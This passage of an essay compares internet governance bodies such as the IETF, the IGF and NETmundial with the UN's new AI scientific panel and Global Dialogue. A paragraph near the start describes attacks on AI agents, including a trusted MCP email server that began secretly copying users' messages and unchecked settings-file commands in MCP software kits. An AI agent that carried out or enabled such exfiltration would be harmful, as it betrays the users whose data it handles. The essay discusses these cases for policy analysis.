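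He means the internet at its beginning, when hardly anyone foresaw a danger to life or national security. He concludes that internet governance is a useful model for AI only if AI poses minimal risks to human safety and government interests. For AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can track, he suggests nuclear controls as a model. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he suggests something closer to the norms that scientists agreed on for genetic engineering.

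By late 2026 the risks were hard to call minimal. Attackers were using AI agents to break into computer systems, and agents' own connections gave attackers new ways in. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for email that users came to trust over 15 versions before it began secretly copying their messages to an outside server. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits passed commands from a settings file to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could alter the file could run any program. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the design assumes trusted settings and leaves application developers to protect them.

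Vermeer's condition may be too strict, though. The internet stopped being harmless in November 1988, when the graduate student Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The IETF still writes the internet's standards, partly because police and courts deal with criminals. Vermeer also stresses that AI is not a single technology. Volunteers could perhaps write the message formats while governments handled dangerous models.

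Even that division assumes that the pressure that spreads a standard will also spread its safety features, and the internet's record on this is discouraging. HTTP became a published standard in 1996 without encryption, so anyone between a user and a website could read or alter the traffic. The IETF had published a way to encrypt it by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not encrypt by default. An unencrypted site could reach the same people as an encrypted one, and its owner avoided the cost and trouble of a certificate, while visitors bore much of the risk.

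Encryption became normal after the service Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and simple, browsers began warning people about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on federal ones. Other fixes have spread less, including a 2005 extension to the domain name system that lets computers check whether its answers are genuine. Adoption of that extension is still below 10 percent.

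MCP's developers have already met the same problem. They moved away from one method of registering applications with servers because many developers lacked the expertise to implement it properly. Researchers found flaws in 96.6% of the servers they tested that used it. The old method remains as a fallback so existing software keeps working. One proposed fix for the problem OX Security found would have prevented every existing server of that type from launching until its author made changes, and such a fix becomes more disruptive as more servers are built.

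The incentive to interoperate therefore encourages safety only where unsafe software has trouble connecting. Browser makers created some of that trouble by warning users, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that agent software could likewise warn users about unverified servers. Such warnings would help against a malicious email tool but would do little about a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the model's connections work equally well whatever its user intends. A developer who skips safety tests keeps every connection and can release sooner. The charter proposed in Vienna excluded "AI agent behavioral security" from its scope, and at least one participant objected.

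Governments cannot simply order the IETF to add safety features either. Vermeer recalls that the IETF once refused an American request to change its protocols so that the authorities could lawfully intercept communications. People who value privacy have good reason to admire that refusal, but the IETF might also refuse a government that wanted agent protocols to include a way of shutting an agent down. Vermeer counts this loss of control among the drawbacks of leaving design to the private sector.

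### Two replies

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, accept that voluntary standards have faults but argue that government regulation has worse ones. (Mueller here is Alexander Mueller of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, not Milton Mueller.) They think regulators are too slow and lack the necessary expertise. European officials had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, because they had assumed that each AI system would serve a particular use. Industry engineers learn of such changes earlier and can try out competing standards before settling on one.

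Competition between standards bodies also helps, in their view, because participants can leave a bad one. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, and several browser developers left the IETF in the mid-1990s and founded W3C because they were tired of the IETF's slow pace and "endless philosophical rat holes".

Mueller and Yoo concede that AI depends less on global uniformity than the internet does, and that some standards, such as those against biased decisions, will cost companies money without an immediate benefit. They still expect companies to adopt many of these, for fear of regulation, lawsuits and public anger. A court might, for example, treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a developer took reasonable care. This is plausible, but much of the pressure would come from the state, and it would last only while companies believed governments were willing to act.

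One proposal for limiting capture is to require consensus within each group of stakeholders, so that companies could not prevail just by outnumbering civil society. That would differ greatly from the IETF, where participants represent only themselves.

Mueller and Yoo are more persuasive about timing. OSI's designers wrote standards before they knew what worked, and Mueller and Yoo warn that premature AI standards could give "only the illusion of safety or security". Bucknall and colleagues want security built in early. They can both be right because their advice applies to different problems. Engineers have known for decades how to verify a program's identity, so standards for that can be written early. But nobody yet has a dependable test of how a model will behave in situations its developers did not foresee, and writing a standard won't produce one.

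In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024) doubts that AI is a separate thing to govern. He considers "AI" a loose name for applications of computing that depend on devices, networks, data and software, and argues that the problems people blame on it appeared earlier with the internet. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* attributes fears of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to three related fallacies. In a later paper, he argues that governing AI as such would mean "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate specific applications instead.

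Some of the engineers in Vienna would agree with him about agents. One said the proposal did not feel specific to AI, and another described agents as just programs talking to each other. On that view, agent protocols are ordinary internet standards, and the IETF can write them without a new mandate.

Milton Mueller's argument is weaker for the models themselves. A model that is good at finding flaws in software will help both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and rules for a particular application won't stop the criminal. Governments also wouldn't need total control of computing to require safety tests for the most capable models, since few companies can build them. They would need an institution that could stop a release, but the IETF has no power to make companies follow even its own standards.

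## The IGF and the UN's forums on AI

Governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) at the Tunis summit in 2005, when they could not agree on who should oversee the internet. Unlike the IETF, which publishes standards that companies can adopt, the IGF publishes little that anyone could comply with. It is also the body most similar to the forum the UN has since built for AI.

### A meeting without decisions

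The Tunis Agenda gives the IGF a broad remit but almost no power. Participants are supposed to discuss internet policy, put separate institutions in touch, spot new problems and help developing countries take part. One clause allows the forum to make recommendations "where appropriate", but the forum has rarely done so. A recommendation from the whole forum would need an agreed text, and governments would send diplomats with instructions to negotiate it. Someone would also have to decide whether an objection from Google or a charity counts as much as one from India, a question the Tunis summit avoided.

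The UN Secretary-General appoints the IGF's advisory group of about 40 people from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. The group chooses the year's themes, invites proposals from the public and selects the sessions. A small campaign group can therefore propose a panel on internet shutdowns and invite an official from a government that orders them. The IGF publishes summaries afterwards, which are not negotiated or binding.

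Critics call the IGF a talking shop. Huston writes that it would struggle to claim success even as "a forum for little other than talk". His main evidence is the dispute over the American role in the root zone, which the forum never resolved. In 2011, India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a separate UN committee on internet policy. In 2013, ICANN, the IETF and the regional address registries issued a joint statement that, in his account, called on the United States to step back from that role. The United States gave it up in 2016, and the forum's main purpose arguably ended then too.

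Huston thinks that last argument is probably too narrow. He credits the IGF with teaching people that the internet is a set of separate markets for networks, devices, servers and applications, whereas a national telephone company had once run everything. This is useful because a minister who thinks one company runs the internet is likely to write a bad law. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, instead values the forum as one of the few places where people from different groups and regions can argue openly about shutdowns, censorship and companies' lack of accountability (APC, 2026).

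Neither benefit is easy to measure, so the IGF's defenders rely mostly on the testimony of people who attend. Critics blame the IGF for failing to do things that governments deliberately kept out of its powers. It would be fairer to judge it by whether officials and companies use what they hear there, and even its supporters have doubts about that. In CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen call for timelier outputs and stronger links to decision-making bodies, but still want the forum to stay "non-negotiating".

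On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent at the end of WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The forum's mandate had been temporary, and governments had renewed it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Writing for the Internet Society, Rosas (2025) called the 2025 decision "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. Huston had predicted eight months earlier that national pressures would end the multistakeholder approach and give the UN a larger role. The decision is only weak evidence that the multistakeholder approach will survive, because governments give up almost nothing by making a forum without powers permanent. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, cautions that the forum's methods still need work.

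The first annual meeting since that decision is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, in Nairobi and online. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", and the organisers expect more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries.

### São Paulo: a text in two days

The NETmundial conference, held in Brazil in April 2014, is the best evidence that a mixed group of stakeholders can agree on a document. After American surveillance had targeted President Dilma Rousseff, her government and the internet's technical organisations called the conference to discuss principles for governing the internet.

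Most of the work took place before the meeting in São Paulo. The organisers collected more than 180 written contributions, and a committee drawn from all the stakeholder groups condensed them into a draft that anyone could annotate online. At the meeting, participants lined up at separate microphones for governments, companies, civil society, and academics and engineers. The chairs called on each line in turn, giving ministers no priority over other speakers. Small drafting groups then revised the text while other participants watched, and the chair presented the result on the second evening.

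The non-binding NETmundial statement lists principles, including human rights and an unfragmented internet, and sets out a roadmap for existing institutions. Russia and Cuba objected to it, and India withheld its endorsement. Many civil society groups were disappointed because the language on mass surveillance was weak and the participants had left net neutrality (equal treatment of traffic by network operators) for later discussion.

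The chair could treat the text as agreed despite these objections, much as an IETF chair can declare rough consensus. In a UN negotiation, Russia could have blocked consensus or forced a vote. But the looser procedure also left governments free to ignore the statement if they disliked it, which limited what it could achieve. NETmundial is a counterexample to the claim that open meetings can't produce a text. It doesn't show that they can settle a conflict between powerful states, and it was a single event whose host badly wanted a result.

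NETmundial+10, held in São Paulo in April 2024, dealt mainly with procedure. Participants agreed on guidelines for running multistakeholder processes, including advice that organisers take account of unequal power among participants and explain how they use the input they receive. This partly answers Milton Mueller's complaint that the word "multistakeholder" leaves open who decides. The guidelines are voluntary, though, and organisers who run poor processes are probably the least likely to follow them.

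### How the UN carried these ideas to AI

The UN had been looking for something stronger than the IGF for several years by then. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Its 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, offered three designs:

- **IGF Plus** would have enlarged the existing forum. A "policy incubator" would have drafted norms for governments and others to adopt, and a help desk would have advised governments that asked for assistance.
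- **Distributed co-governance** borrowed from bodies such as the IETF and ICANN. Voluntary networks would have formed around particular problems and written norms, leaving governments to decide whether to turn them into law.
- **A digital commons architecture** would have treated parts of the digital world as shared resources, somewhat like outer space. Coalitions would have worked on separate problems and reported to a yearly meeting, with the UN as a light coordinator.

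The second design was the most ambitious attempt to copy the internet's technical institutions. But the IETF's standards spread because systems need to be compatible with each other, and a network's norms on facial recognition, for example, would not have spread for that reason.

Guterres's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) leaned towards the IGF Plus model. It called for a high-level body to give the IGF more direction, and in 2022 he appointed a Leadership Panel for the forum. The UN did not create the model's policy incubator, the part most likely to have answered the criticism that the IGF is a talking shop. The Roadmap also promised a multistakeholder advisory body on AI, which Guterres set up in October 2023.

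A few days later, Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, drew three lessons for it from the internet's history: people with different knowledge have to work together, poorer countries must take part from the beginning, and civil society must be included. These lessons are about who should take part, and they don't help much with the harder problem of what participants should be able to decide.

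The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was strongest on the exclusion of countries from AI governance. The body examined seven international AI initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. It recommended seven measures: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. Only the standards exchange had much to do with bodies like the IETF, which would be one of many organisations sharing information through it.

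Governments were meanwhile negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that they adopted on 22 September 2024. In July 2024, engineers who had helped build the internet and the web, including Tim Berners-Lee, complained in an open letter to Guterres and his technology envoy that states were writing the text among themselves, with only weak ways for others to contribute. They feared that the compact would centralise control of the internet.

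The final Compact was more favorable to the existing institutions than the engineers had feared. Afnic points out that it acknowledges the IGF as "the primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues". For AI, however, governments committed to creating a new scientific panel and a new global dialogue, and they spent much of 2025 negotiating the rules. In the third revision of their draft, published in June 2025, they made explicit that the rules did not cover military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

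### The scientific panel

The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picks candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, none can work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy.

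Governments kept control of appointments, but the resolution gives them no right to approve the panel's findings. This is an advantage over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But governments may also find it easier to disown findings they did not approve.

The United States did not block the resolution in 2025, but it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to avoid technologies that would decide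 economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee with links to a state-owned bank.

WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China. In Dubai in 2012, by contrast, dozens of countries had sided with the United States. But a government gives up little by supporting a panel that can't tell it what to do. The British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish those procedures. That was probably the most useful advice anyone gave that day, because the panel has only its credibility to rely on.

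### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations took part. CADE puts total attendance at more than 3,000, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at more than 4,200.

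Governments and other participants met in the same building, but the organisers gave governments more time in the opening plenary debate. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has two hours for governments, followed by one hour for other participants. The four thematic discussions were more mixed, since both states and stakeholders could apply to co-chair them. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, helped lead one of these discussions and describes the experience in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Speakers from the floor had to register beforehand.

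Participants in Geneva did not vote or adopt a text. The two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; human rights, especially those of children, need protection throughout; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

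Delegations in Geneva are unlikely to oppose any of these, but the third may overstate the agreement. A review on EJIL: Talk! of the written statements found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly. The statements offered very little on where governments might deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. According to EJIL: Talk!, there is more hope for commitments on access to the technology, which fits the UN's work on development.

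Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, repeat the talking-shop charge more sharply. They argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed, so another place to describe them adds little. The UN can't turn the discussions into enforceable commitments, and neither the delegates nor the scientific panel's preliminary report said much about which companies and governments were responsible. Aneja and Gupta also think the absence of the United States can't be ignored, given its influence over the industry and over other countries' policies.

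They credit the organisers for the consultations beforehand. More than half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. That is a better start than the internet's institutions made, judged by Komaitis's second lesson. The Dialogue did less well on his third. Civil society coalitions later asked for two weeks' notice of speaking slots, help with visas and some way to contribute for people who did not get to speak, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They also urged the next Co-Chairs to attend the IGF.

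In a keynote published by APC (2026), Raman Jit Singh Chima told the ministers he felt uneasy that they were under pressure to design institutions for AI while still working out how to govern the internet. He also said they weren't starting from scratch.

### Two forums compared

The two forums are most alike in that neither can make rules for anyone. Their procedures differ more than one would expect from their descriptions.

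| | IGF | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Internet and related digital policy | AI, except military uses |
| Length | Five days in 2026 | Up to two days a year |
| Who sets the agenda | Advisory group drawn from all groups | Two Co-Chairs appointed by the General Assembly's President |
| Where sessions come from | Mostly proposals from the public | Themes chosen by the Co-Chairs |
| Who can speak | All groups, usually in the same sessions | All groups, with a separate segment for governments |
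| Scientific input | No standing panel | Annual report from the scientific panel |
| Written result | Summaries that nobody negotiates | Co-Chairs' summary; in 2027, also understandings agreed by governments |
| Future | Permanent | Open to review in the session that starts in September 2027 |

Governments have more control over the AI forum than over the IGF in nearly every respect. The forum's Co-Chairs may consult widely, as those of 2026 did, but they are diplomats who answer to other diplomats. A charity that wants to put an awkward subject on the IGF's programme in Nairobi can write a proposal, whereas at the AI forum in Geneva it had to persuade an ambassador.

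The entry on written results matters most. The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution requires its Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, a task nobody at the IGF has ever had. Other groups can send contributions, but only governments will decide what is agreed. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

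The UN has partly answered the criticism that its forums are talking shops, but only governments take part in the decisive step. At NETmundial, all the groups drafted the text together instead. Governments would probably have taken less notice of a text written that way. They may find it just as hard to write their own, because the inclusivity that makes the process legitimate also makes agreement harder, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

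In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing AI for development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft included provisions on the panel and the Dialogue. The European Union complained that it tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against. Several of these governments had supported the panel in February, when the United States was almost alone in opposing it.

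Zambia abstained for the more practical reason that nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The resolution that created the forum directs the UN to support it from existing resources and leaves travel costs to voluntary donors, so the countries it was meant to bring in may depend on donations to attend.
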